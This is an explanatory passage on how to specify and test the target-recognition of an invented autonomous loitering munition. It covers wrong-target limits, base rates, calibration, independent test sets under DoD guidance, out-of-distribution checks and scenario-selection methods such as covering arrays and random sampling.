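A condition gives little protection if nobody can check whether it is met. The munition can measure its position, the time and the light, but it cannot detect whether people are still in a village that the map marks as abandoned, so someone must find out before launch. The guidebook also warns that narrowing the conditions may not be enough to make the specification adequate, because the people writing it do not know every situation the system will meet.

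The specification therefore needs a default for doubtful cases. The directive allows the weapon either to end the engagement or to get input from the operator. The invented munition has no radio link in flight, so it has to end the engagement and resume its search.

Defining doubt solely by the recogniser's own confidence score would be risky, since the experimental Air Force recogniser was very confident in answers that were mostly wrong. The invented specification also counts a target as doubtful, and forbids the munition to attack, if trees or buildings hide more than a third of the vehicle or if the label changes between successive images. Testers can observe both signs themselves, and can stage them to see what the munition does.

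### Error limits

The wrong-target rate is the share of the weapon's attacks that are directed at something other than a permitted target. For the invented munition, the limit is 2%. If 100 flights produce 60 attacks and three of those are directed at wrong targets, the rate is 5%. Dividing by flights instead of attacks would understate it as 3%.

Within the 2%, the invented specification sets lower limits for attacks on civilian or friendly vehicles, and still lower limits for ambulances and buses, because a single limit would treat a dive at a decoy and a dive at a full bus as equally serious. It also needs a minimum success rate, because a manufacturer could otherwise reduce errors by making a munition that hardly ever attacks.

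The wrong-target rate also depends on the mix of objects in the area. Suppose the recogniser correctly labels 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. Among 10 tanks and 10 other vehicles, it would produce an average of 9.5 correct "tank" labels and 0.1 wrong ones, so about 1% of its "tank" labels would be wrong. Among 2 tanks and 60 other vehicles, it would average 1.9 correct labels and 0.6 wrong ones, so 24% would be wrong. A munition choosing at random among these labels would therefore meet the 2% limit in the first area but far exceed it in the second, even though the recogniser is equally good in both. For this reason, the specification fixes a reference mix of 5 permitted targets and 20 other vehicles. To meet the limit with that mix, the recogniser could mistake only about one in 200 other vehicles for a permitted target.

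| Item | Requirement for the invented munition |
|---|---|
| Permitted target | A working enemy tracked vehicle with a turret and a visible gun |
| Forbidden | Everything else, including wrecks and decoys |
| Area and time | 4 by 5 kilometres and 30 minutes; every attack must finish within both |
| Conditions | Daylight, 5 kilometres' visibility, open farmland without snow, no inhabited buildings, no friendly armour, no ground fighting yet |
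| Doubtful object | No attack; resume the search |
| Position lost or time expired | No attack; end the flight and make the warhead safe |
| All wrong targets | At most 2% of attacks, on the reference mix |
| Civilian or friendly vehicles | At most 0.5% of attacks |
| Ambulances and buses | At most 0.1% of attacks |
| Success | Attacks a permitted target on at least 70% of flights with one in clear view |

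If the 100 flights took place under these conditions, the manufacturer, the tester and the brigade would all get the same results. The munition attacked a permitted target on 57 of 75 opportunities, or 76%, which is above the minimum. Three of its 60 attacks, or 5%, were wrong, which is above the limit. Determining how many attacks are needed to show statistically that a munition meets the limit is a separate problem. Harm to people near a correctly chosen tank does not count towards the wrong-target rate, although it may be an unintended engagement under the directive. It needs its own limit, based on the warhead's effects and the distance to anyone nearby.

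The 2% is a choice, and armed forces demand far lower probabilities for some other dangers. According to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), the limit on the probability of catastrophic failure in systems containing explosives and similar materials is typically below one in a million. A 2% probability is 20,000 times as high as one in a million. An accidental explosion differs from a wrong choice of target, and people choose wrong targets too, but an army would have to explain why it tolerated such a large gap.

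### Scoring the decision as well as the outcome

A munition can attack the right target even after making a mistake. If the munition in the earlier example picked at random among the four tanks and the mislabelled excavator, it would attack a tank on about 80% of flights. A tester who looked only at outcomes would pass those flights, although the recogniser mislabelled the excavator on every flight.

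A munition can also follow the specification exactly and still attack the wrong target. Suppose it attacks a tank that was wrecked by an engine fire that left no visible mark, and that the crew abandoned an hour ago. The attack counts towards the wrong-target rate because the commander needs to know how often such errors happen, but retraining the recogniser would not help.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers cannot verify a system's decisions from mission results alone. There are too many possible situations to test, and testers cannot draw a representative sample because nobody knows how often each situation will arise. They also need to see how the system reached its decision, a process the paper divides into perceiving what is there, reasoning about it and selecting an action.

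Three different faults could explain the attack on the tractor. The recogniser may have labelled the tractor as a tank, which is a fault of perception. It may have labelled the tractor correctly, but the software that combines successive images may then have confused the tractor with a tank behind it, which is a fault of reasoning. Or the munition may have had an accurate picture of both vehicles and ranked the tractor first, which is a fault of selection. The attack looks the same in all three cases, but each fault needs a different repair.

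Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incomplete picture of the world from an incorrect one. A munition might fail to detect a bus beside a tank, or it might detect the bus but label it as a wall. In the second case, engineers need to know whether the error came from the algorithm or from the images used to train it.

For the invented munition, testers could score four things on each flight: whether it detected every object in view, whether it labelled them correctly, whether it followed its rules given those labels, and whether it attacked a permitted target. Only the last score counts towards the 2%. The others help testers judge whether a good result is likely to happen again in another setting.

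The paper illustrates the need for diagnosis with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as she crossed a road at night, away from a crosswalk. When the paper was written, investigators had not established whether the cause was a hardware failure, a software defect or a deliberate design choice. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Part of the fault therefore lay in the situations the designers had planned for, and fixing a sensor would not have corrected it.

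This kind of scoring has practical limits. The equipment that records a system's internal steps adds weight and uses space and power, which are scarce on a small munition. Some AI systems also don't cleanly separate perceiving, reasoning and selecting. If a single network turned camera images directly into a choice of target, testers might have no separate steps to score.

### Finding hazards in the commands

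Testers can score decisions only in the situations they think to stage. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous situations from a system's design. The Department of Defense lists STPA among methods that can help with requirements for autonomous systems.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of civilians or friendly troops, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing what each person or system controls. In the invented case, the commander orders the launch, the crew enters the area and time, and the software commands the dive. The diagram also shows the information each controller receives, such as reports of friendly positions or images from the camera.

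For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it or to omit it. They also ask when it would be dangerous to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They work out what could cause each unsafe action and write a requirement to prevent it. The table applies the method to the invented munition, whose dive takes 12 seconds.

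| Command | Unsafe action | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The commander gives it after friendly tanks have entered the area | Confirm friendly positions within 10 minutes before launch, and bar entry until the flight ends |
| Dive | The software gives it for an excavator | Attack only if all the required features are visible |
| Break off | The software omits it when the label changes to "bus" during the dive | Break off after any change of label, until too close to turn away |
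| Dive | The software gives it too late, so the munition hits after the time limit | Start no dive later than 29 minutes 48 seconds |
| Search | The software continues it after losing track of its position | End the flight if the position is uncertain |

The method's main advantage is that it can identify hazards like the unsafe launch, which an analysis limited to component failures could easily miss. Every part of the munition works and the recogniser correctly labels a tank, but the munition destroys a friendly crew because the commander's information is out of date.

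STPA does not estimate how likely these events are, and analysts can still overlook a command or a cause. They can use it to identify a dive at an excavator as a hazard, but not to predict which excavators the recogniser will mistake for tanks.

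## Testing target recognition on data

Testers show the recogniser images of vehicles they have already identified and count its errors, such as excavators it mistakes for tanks. This is usually the cheapest way to test how a weapon chooses targets, because testers can run thousands of stored images in an afternoon without an aircraft or a warhead. But the results depend heavily on where the images came from and whether the developers had already seen them.

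### The four datasets

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It divides the data into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers teach the recogniser with it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers check how learning is going and adjust settings | Developers and testers |
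| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished recogniser | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the recogniser will perform in operations | Testers only |

"Validation" here means checking the software on images left out of its training, which is narrower than checking that a weapon meets the army's need. Developers often rotate images between the training and validation sets. They split the images into several groups, train on all but one, check the result on the remaining group, and repeat until each group has been left out once.

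Testers need the developers' data to know which examples were used to build the recogniser. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for providing these data, and test organisations help to write access to them into contracts. These contract terms matter because companies may claim that key data are proprietary and refuse to share them, as the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems.

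Developers don't get the same access to the independent test set, because people who can see a test tend to fit their product to it, even if they don't intend to cheat. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented munition builds 20 versions of its recogniser, each of which would label 90% of vehicles correctly in the long run. It tries them on 500 test images and keeps the one with the best score. If the versions' errors are unrelated, luck alone will raise the best score to about 92.5%. The effect is smaller if the versions make similar mistakes, but it grows with the number of versions.

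Withholding the images prevents this only while their contents stay secret. If testers describe each failure in detail and the manufacturer fixes them one by one, the next score on the same images will be too high. According to the manual, the independent set is expected to grow over time, which helps if the new images are also kept from the developers.

The independent set must include unfamiliar cases as well as images that resemble the training data, to test whether the recogniser copes with changing conditions. It should also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The recogniser would meet unfamiliar cases in a war. The Department of Defense points out that there are no realistic data on how adversaries will behave in future conflicts, and that adversaries conceal their plans and capabilities. For the invented munition, an unfamiliar case might be a new model of tank or a combine harvester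 sold only in the enemy's country.

Developers commonly make a test set by setting aside part of their data, but this does not meet the requirement. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), they typically set aside 10% to 30% for testing, and may divide that portion again to supply outside testers. The resulting independent set shares no images with the training set, as the manual requires. But its images probably come from the same sites, seasons and cameras as the training images, so they include little that is new to the system.

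The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with correct labels. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the hypothetical munition's recogniser but would not cover a search pattern the munition had learned by reinforcement.

No later version had appeared by July 2026, and the official list *DoW Manuals & Publications* still gave the December 2024 text unchanged (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's newer name). The rules may yet change, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 calls for standardised testing methods for national security AI, according to *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, by the advocacy group ARI.

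### Measures of error

When testers check whether the recogniser labels objects as targets correctly, each object has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a target that the recogniser labels as a target, and a false negative (FN) is a target that it misses. A false positive (FP) is some other object that it labels as a target, and a true negative (TN) is another object that it correctly leaves alone. Three measures follow:

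- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the recogniser finds.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its "target" labels that are right.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of other objects that it labels as targets.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be very misleading when targets are rare. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would be 99.99999% accurate but useless, because it would miss every attack.

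Some scores combine precision and recall. The best known is F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and treats the two as equally important. A recogniser with 99% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 88%, and so does one with 80% precision and 99% recall. But 1% of the first recogniser's "target" labels are wrong, compared with 20% of the second's. The department expects that commanders would usually prefer one such system to the other, and it wants testers to check that developers trained the recogniser with the right priorities.

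Testers also have to decide which mistakes matter. Many published scores count confusing two models of tank as an error, but this makes no difference to the invented munition if both are permitted targets. Confusing a bus with either tank is much worse. Testers can group the labels to separate the two kinds of mistake.

Testers also need to measure the false-positive rate per vehicle, with the munition's rule against attacking when the label changes in force. Suppose the munition takes 20 images of each lorry it passes, and the false-positive rate is 1% per image. If the errors were unrelated, 18% of lorries would be labelled "tank" at least once, but practically none would get that label in all 20 images. Real errors are likely to be related, because a pipe on a lorry's roof that looks like a gun in one image will probably look like one in the next. The rule would therefore catch fewer errors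 than it would if they were unrelated.

### The base-rate problem

The mix of vehicles affects precision far more near a town than in the earlier example. Suppose again that the invented recogniser has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% per vehicle. Testers try it on 500 targets and 500 civilian vehicles. It correctly labels 475 targets and mistakes 5 civilian vehicles for targets, so its precision is 475/480, or 99%.

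The munition then searches an area that contains a town, 10 targets and 5,000 civilian vehicles. On average, the recogniser labels 9.5 targets correctly and mistakes 50 civilian vehicles for targets. Civilian vehicles therefore make up about 84% of the 59.5 vehicles it labels as targets.

If f is the false-positive rate, N the number of other vehicles, r the recall and T the number of targets, the expected share of target labels that are wrong is about fN / (fN + rT). To cut this share to 8% in the town, f would have to be 0.08 × 9.5 / (0.92 × 5,000), or about 1 in 6,050, a sixtyfold improvement. In an area with 10 targets and 290 civilian vehicles, only 0.5% of the improved recogniser's target labels would be wrong.

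| Vehicles present | Wrong "target" labels at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 | At 1 in 6,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 targets, 500 civilian | 1% | 0.02% |
| 10 targets, 290 civilian | 23% | 0.5% |
| 10 targets, 5,000 civilian | 84% | 8% |

If the munition picks at random among the objects it labels as targets, these are also its wrong-target rates. Even the improved recogniser would then exceed the specification's 2% limit in the town, where meeting it requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 25,800. The operating envelope already excludes inhabited buildings, and this calculation is another reason to keep that rule.

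Developers can lower the false-positive rate without retraining the recogniser by raising the confidence threshold for declaring a target, but this also lowers recall. If a stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and recall from 95% to 80%, about 38% of the labels in the town would be wrong instead of 84%. Testers compare the available trade-offs by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at many thresholds, which gives an ROC curve.

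A balanced test of 1,000 vehicles, 500 of them civilian, is far too small to confirm an error rate like 1 in 6,050. A recogniser with that rate would make no mistakes on the civilian vehicles in about 92% of such tests, but one with ten times that rate would also make none in about 44% of them.

### Calibration

Most recognisers attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that of all the objects labelled "tank" with 90% confidence, 90% really are tanks. To measure calibration, testers sort the labels into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share that are correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

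Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in band b − average confidence in band b|

where n_b is the number of labels in band b and n is the total. Suppose the invented recogniser produces 1,000 "tank" labels:

| Average confidence | Labels | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 0 points |
| 85% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 15 points |
| 75% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 25, or 7 percentage points. Testers should report each band separately, because the average doesn't show that only the top band is reliable. The experimental Air Force recogniser described earlier had a gap of about 65 points between its confidence and accuracy.

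Calibration also depends on the mix of vehicles. On a test set with equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, a calibrated confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the object is a tank. If there are 500 civilian vehicles for every tank, and they look the same as those in the test, the odds fall to 19 to 500, so fewer than 4% of the objects labelled as tanks with 95% confidence would be tanks. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the mix, but a commander will seldom know how many civilian vehicles are in the search area.

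### Checking that the data cover the conditions of use

Testers need a record of each image's place, date, weather, sensor, viewing angle and individual vehicle. The manual also requires data cards, which explain how developers collected, processed and used a dataset. With these records, testers can work out which conditions are missing from the data.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* suggests two kinds of measure. One compares the combinations of conditions in a dataset with those in the operational environment, and the other assesses how similar the test data are to the training data.

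*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives formulas for counting combinations. Coverage is the number of combinations in the dataset divided by the number of valid ones. Suppose the manufacturer photographs vehicles on stubble under a high sun, on grass under cloud, and on ploughed land under a low sun, each from a shallow, a middle and a steep angle.

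| What testers count | Possible | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conditions | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Pairs of conditions | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Combinations of all three | 27 | 9 | 33% |

The recogniser's training data include no images of ploughed land under a high sun, so it may have learned to associate furrows with long shadows. A checklist of single conditions would not reveal this gap, because ploughed land and a high sun each appear separately in the data.

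The other formula compares two datasets. It divides the number of combinations that appear in use but not in training by the total number that appear in use. If the army plans to fight on ploughed land in all three kinds of light and from all three angles, it will meet nine full combinations. The training images contain only the three with a low sun, so six of the nine, or 67%, are missing.

Evidence that such counts predict performance is mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier research in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. But *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) acknowledges that the usefulness of these methods has depended heavily on the dataset. The counts can include only conditions that somebody recorded. If nobody noted whether the vehicles were muddy, coverage could reach 100%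 without a single muddy tank. The counts also treat a combination with one image the same as one with a thousand.

Engineers can use distance measures to compare test images with training images without listing the conditions. Before a network labels an image, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, called features. Engineers can measure how far each test image's features are from those of the nearest training images. If nearly all the distances are tiny, the test mostly repeats the training material. Large distances are harder to interpret, because an image can be unusual in a way that does not affect the label. In Shaya's radar experiments, a simpler measure, the distance from the nearest training angle, was likewise only a rough guide to accuracy.

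Whichever measure they use, testers should report results for each condition separately. Suppose they show the invented recogniser 5,000 images of tanks, of which 4,000 are on stubble, 800 on grass and 200 on ploughed land. It finds 97% of the tanks on stubble, 93% of those on grass and 60% of those on ploughed land. Overall recall is 95%, even though the munition would miss two in five tanks on ploughed land. Per-condition results also let testers recalculate the average for the ground where the army expects to fight.

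### Synthetic images

Real pictures of enemy tanks in every season and on every kind of ground are hard to get, so developers and testers often make synthetic ones. They may alter real photographs, blend several together, or generate new images with a simulator or another AI model. The manual allows synthetic data in both the training set and the independent test set, but test plans must clearly identify which data are synthetic.

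The main problem is that a recogniser may rely on patterns nobody has noticed. The Department of Defense explains that a model trained on synthetic data will work in the real world only if those data share the relevant patterns with real data, and that developers usually do not know in advance which patterns are relevant. For instance, a simulator might draw tanks with perfectly sharp edges, and the recogniser might learn to identify tanks by those edges.

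The department suggests some partial checks. One is principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways a set of images varies. If it gives very different results for the real and synthetic images, the generator probably has a flaw. Developers can also watch for a growing gap between scores on real and synthetic images during training. Testers can compare which parts of the image most influence the label in real and synthetic images.

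A direct comparison of real and synthetic images is easier to interpret. Testers of the invented munition could take 200 real images of tanks on stubble and generate synthetic versions of the same scenes. If the recogniser finds 95% of the synthetic tanks but only 80% of the real ones, testers have little reason to trust its score on synthetic images of ploughed land. Matching scores would be encouraging, though the generator might still depict ploughed land inaccurately.

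Synthetic images are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating error rates. Panev and colleagues used them this way and found that aerial detectors did poorly on urban scenes. If a system fails on a synthetic image, testers have a reason to collect real images of that setting, but a success is much weaker evidence, particularly if the same generator also supplied the training images.

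### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A standard recogniser has a fixed list of labels and may apply one of them to an object that fits none. In an example from *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence. The invented recogniser might also mislabel an excavator with high confidence if its training images contained no excavators.

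Researchers try to catch such errors with a second check that scores how familiar each object looks. If the score is too low, the system rejects the label. The invented munition would treat a rejected object as doubtful and not attack it.

The 2025 survey *Towards Open World Detection* names two common measures of these checks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar object gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar objects that the check accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

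PLUM, a check designed by Lee and colleagues, requires no retraining of the detector. It takes features from inside the detector's box around an object, using a network layer before those specialised for the known labels, because the later layers are not trained to keep information about anything else. PLUM then measures how far these features lie from the average for each known class, allowing for how much familiar objects normally vary. Finally, it ranks the result against those of familiar objects whose boxes are similar in size and touch the edge of the image in the same way, if at all. The giraffe ranked in the bottom 0.2%, while a real horse ranked near the top.

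The comparison by size matters because small and large objects produce different scores even when both are familiar. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with made-up data in which half the boxes are small and half are large. A single threshold gave an AUROC of 71 and caught none of the large unfamiliar objects. Separate thresholds for small and large boxes raised the AUROC to 92. The same problem would arise with a loitering munition, because a vehicle fills more of the image as the munition approaches.

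On standard sets of everyday photographs and driving scenes, PLUM had AUROCs between 91.5 and 97.5, the best of the compared methods that used no external models. These figures make the method sound more reliable than it would be in practice. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar objects followed bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUROC of 91.5 that accepted 95% of familiar objects would also accept about 38% of unfamiliar ones, and one with an AUROC of 97.5 would accept about 13%.

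Lee and colleagues can also guarantee a limit on how often the check rejects familiar objects, but only if new familiar objects are statistically similar to the reference ones. A new camera or season could break that condition. The guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar objects the check catches.

The standard benchmark has flaws as well. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people and dining tables, which the detectors had been trained to recognize, in images that were supposed to contain only unknown objects. In one set, a detector made no confident prediction on 59% of the images, so the usual scores ignored whatever unknown objects those images contained. If the invented munition overlooked an unfamiliar bus, it would not attack the bus, but it might then attack a tank beside it.

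The familiar and unfamiliar images also usually come from different collections, so a check might score well by recognising the style of photograph. As a control, Lee and colleagues propose running the check on patches of background that contain no object. The AUROC should then be 50. Any other result means the check can tell the collections apart even when no object is present.

Montoya and colleagues also sorted unknown objects by how closely they resembled the known ones. Detectors found the similar objects more easily but also mistook them for known objects more often. The unfamiliar objects that the invented munition is most likely to mistake for targets are therefore probably excavators and tracked farm machines. A test full of cows and barns would make the check look better than it is.

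Even a good check may leave most of a recogniser's target labels wrong where targets are rare. Suppose a check catches 80% of the 50 false labels in the town and wrongly rejects 5% of the real targets. About 10 false labels and 9 correct ones remain, so more than half are still wrong.

### Faults that make scores too high

Splitting near-duplicate images between the training and test sets is among the easiest mistakes to make. If a camera films one tank for 40 seconds at 25 frames per second, it produces 1,000 almost identical images. If developers put a random fifth of them in the test set, about 96% of those test images will have an adjacent frame in the training set, so the recogniser can score well on them just by memorising the tank. A warning sign is a score that falls sharply when testers divide the images by flight, site or individual vehicle instead of at random.

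Images from a single site or season cause a related problem, because the recogniser can learn the background. Testers can cover the vehicles, as Shaya did, and check whether the recogniser still identifies them more often than chance. They can also hold back all images from one site or season and test on those, much as the *ATRNet-STAR* radar benchmark did with different scenes.

Labels can be wrong in the same way as the recogniser. Suppose people label 100 thermal images by eye, and the recogniser then classifies the same images. Ten show heated decoys, but the labellers mark all 100 as tanks, and so does the recogniser. Its measured precision is 100%, although its true precision is 90%. Testers should suspect this problem if a recogniser appears never to mistake a decoy for a tank, and they can detect it by comparing the labels with a separate record, such as the range's log of what stood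 where.

Even ordinary labelling mistakes matter when the required error rate is very low. If a test set of 6,050 vehicles labelled civilian includes six tanks, a recogniser that correctly identifies the tanks will appear to have made six false positives, when only one would be expected at an error rate of 1 in 6,050. The Department of Defense warns that manual labelling is often inadequate and that accurate labels require people who know the subject.

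A dataset can also contain too many examples of the object the recogniser is meant to find. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls this "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures without any because their training images contained so many. A recogniser trained mostly on pictures of tanks might report tanks in empty fields. Testers can check for this with a large set of images that contain no vehicles.

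Testers can check for overconfidence by showing the recogniser several hundred objects that match none of its labels and comparing its confidence scores for them with its scores for real tanks. If the two ranges overlap heavily, a confidence threshold will not protect unfamiliar objects from being identified as targets. Measuring average calibration on familiar images would not reveal this problem.

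Finally, the recogniser the testers measured may differ from the one in the weapon. Developers often compress a network to fit it on a small computer, and the Department of Defense requires testers to consider how this affects performance. Training on the same images can also produce a different model each time. For the invented munition, testers should therefore run the independent test set on the munition's own computer, with the exact version of the recogniser the army will use.

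## Choosing scenarios and running them in simulation

Testers use stored images to check how the recogniser labels objects, but the munition also has to choose among moving vehicles in a scene that changes as it flies. They test that choice with scenarios, each specifying a combination of conditions and events. They cannot try every combination, so they select some and run most of those in simulation.

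### Counting the scenarios

Twenty-five factors are enough to produce the Department of Defense's figure of billions to trillions of possible situations. The department's guidebook lists 10 weather factors, 8 terrain factors and 7 kinds of background traffic and clutter, such as pedestrians and wildlife. If each had only three levels, there would be 3^25, or about 847 billion, combinations, not counting what enemy or friendly forces might do.

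A shorter list for the invented munition has 12 factors with four levels each.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Ground | Stubble, grass, ploughed land, bare dry soil |
| Height of the sun | 10°, 25°, 40°, 55° |
| Cloud | Clear, scattered, broken, overcast |
| Visibility | 5, 8, 12, 20 kilometres |
| Wind | Calm, light, moderate, strong |
| Distance at first sighting | 300, 500, 750, 1,000 metres |
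| Side of the tank in view | Front, left, right, rear |
| Number of tanks | 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| Number of other vehicles | 1, 5, 20, 60 |
| Nearest other vehicle | Tractor, excavator, lorry, bus |
| Share of the tank hidden | None, 10%, 25%, 50% |
| Enemy behaviour | Parked, driving in column, scattering, mixing with civilian traffic |

Twelve factors with four possible values each give 4^12, or 16,777,216, scenarios. At 30 minutes each, flying them all one after another would take about 957 years without a break. Fifteen such factors would give more than a billion scenarios, and 20 would give about 1.1 trillion.

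A narrower operating envelope that ruled out two of the four levels for each of three factors would reduce the number of scenarios to 2,097,152. But the list also omits many conditions, such as the sun at 32 degrees, and each scenario would need more than one run if the result varied by chance.

If a simulated flight takes one second, 1,000 processors can run all 16.8 million scenarios in under five hours, but would need 35 years to run 1.1 trillion. The Department of Defense expects faster-than-real-time simulation to cover trillions of scenarios, which would require much quicker runs or far more processors. It also warns that some decision software works properly only in real time. At real-time speed, even the 16.8 million scenarios would take 1,000 processors almost a year.

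### Designed experiments

Designed experiments vary several factors at once to estimate the effect of each. They work well for testing tyres, and US defence regulations require scientific test techniques, which include such designs. But each design depends on assumptions about how the factors combine.

Suppose the invented recogniser finds 95% of tanks in all conditions except on ploughed land under a low sun, where shadows in the furrows reduce the rate to 55%. The testers, who don't know this, want to study ground, sun and distance at two levels each, but they test only four of the eight combinations to save money.

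| Ground | Sun | Distance | Tanks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble | High | 1,000 metres | 95% |
| Ploughed | High | 300 metres | 95% |
| Stubble | Low | 300 metres | 95% |
| Ploughed | Low | 1,000 metres | 55% |

Distance makes no difference here, but increasing it appears to lower the result by 20 percentage points, because the two results at 1,000 metres average 75% and the two at 300 metres average 95%. The same calculation gives a drop of 20 points for ploughed land and 20 for a low sun. The plan would give the right answers if each factor acted separately, but ploughed land and a low sun act together, and these four tests cannot separate their joint effect from an effect of distance. Testing the other four combinations would reveal the mistake.

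Larger designs can measure joint effects, but testers have to decide in advance which ones to look for. These designs also work only if performance changes smoothly between the tested levels, and Shaya's radar results showed that a recogniser's performance may not. Designed experiments are therefore more useful for measuring a few known influences than for finding unknown ones.

### Combinatorial testing

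Combinatorial testing assumes instead that most faults appear whenever a few particular conditions occur together, whatever the other conditions are. Testers choose a set of scenarios in which every pair of levels from different factors occurs at least once. The 12 factors form 66 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so there are 1,056 combinations to cover. Each scenario covers 66 of them. For triples, there are 220 groups of three factors with 64 combinations each, or 14,080 combinations.

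Mathematicians call such a set a covering array. *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* (Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to build a covering array one factor at a time. To cover all pairs, a computer starts with the 16 combinations of the first two factors. It then adds the third factor, giving each existing test the level that covers the most new pairs, and creates extra tests for any pairs still missing. It repeats this for each remaining factor.

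The resulting test sets can be small. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a set of 24 tests that covers every pair of conditions in a problem the size of the munition's, two fewer than the previous record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes larger arrays, including those in its *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, which cover every combination of four conditions when each factor has six levels.

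| Factors and levels | Possible scenarios | Combinations to cover | Tests in the published set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 factors, 4 levels | 16,777,216 | 1,056 pairs | 24 | Colbourn and colleagues |
| 12 factors, 3 levels | 531,441 | 5,940 triples | 45 | Colbourn and colleagues |
| 12 factors, 6 levels | 2,176,782,336 | 641,520 groups of four | 4,295 | NIST |

Covering all 14,080 triples for the munition takes at least 64 tests, because any three factors have 64 combinations and each test covers only one of them. Forbes and colleagues give an approximate upper limit of t × v^t × log(vk), where t is the number of conditions combined, v the number of levels and k the number of factors. With natural logarithms, this comes to about 743 tests. The minimum is probably much lower, since the same formula gives 124 tests for pairs, and 24 are enough to cover them all.

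A set of tests that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a fault that requires three or more. Suppose the munition attacks a tractor only if the ground is ploughed, the sun is at 10 degrees, the tank is facing away, a quarter of the tank is hidden, and the tractor is the nearest other vehicle. Those five factors have 1,024 combinations, so 24 tests have about a 2% chance at best of including this one, unless testers have reason to suspect it. Failures in ordinary software can involve up to six conditions at once. A recogniser's failures may also depend on details of the image that no tester has listed.

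The method also works best for faults that appear every time a scenario is run. If the munition made this mistake in only one in ten runs of the right scenario, a single run would have a 90% chance of missing it.

### Random sampling

Testers can also draw scenarios at random, weighting each condition by how often they expect it in use. This is the most direct of the methods for estimating the wrong-target rate in service, because the share of wrong attacks in the sample is an unbiased estimate of that rate if the expectations are right.

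Random sampling often misses rare situations. Suppose planners expect a bus near the tanks on one flight in 500. In 300 random flights, there is a 55% chance that no bus appears. Testers can instead run 1,000 simulated flights with a bus and 1,000 without, then weight the results by how often each case is expected. If the wrong-target rate is 10% with a bus and 1% without, and the munition attacks equally often in both cases, the overall rate is 0.002 × 10% + 0.998 × 1%, or 1.02%. Testers should also report the 10%, because a commander who sees buses in the area needs that figure.

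The expected frequencies are the weak part of this method. As Sparrow and colleagues argued, nobody knows how often each situation will arise, and an enemy who learns which situations confuse the munition can make them common.

In automatic domain randomisation, software varies the surroundings and the sensor's faults over wide ranges, without trying to match expected use. The Department of Defense recommends this method for producing unusual cases that testers would not have written. The department also warns that experts must set realistic ranges and that badly chosen randomisation can bias the results.

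When many runs are feasible, random sampling can find faults that a small covering array would probably miss. If every combination is equally likely, the five-condition fault occurs in one scenario in 1,024, so about 3,070 random runs give a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. A simulator can easily do that many runs, which would be impossible in most live trials.

### Letting early results guide later ones

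In sequential testing, testers use the results so far to choose what to try next. For example, they might make five flights over each of the four kinds of ground. If two flights fail over ploughed land and none fail elsewhere, the next flights should probably be over ploughed land. Testers risk leaving a condition too early, however. If the munition failed on one flight in ten over grass, it would still have a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

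Bayesian methods let testers include earlier knowledge in their estimates. Suppose simulations lead testers to expect a 90% success rate on ploughed land, and they give this expectation the weight of 20 flights, 18 of them successful. If ten live flights then produce six successes, the updated estimate is (18 + 6) / (20 + 10), or 80%.

The estimate depends on how much weight the testers gave the simulations. If they had counted the simulations as 200 live flights, the estimate would be 186/210, or 89%, and the poor live results would hardly have changed it. Testers therefore need to justify the weight before the live flights, and they should show how the estimate changes with other weights.

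### Automated search for failures

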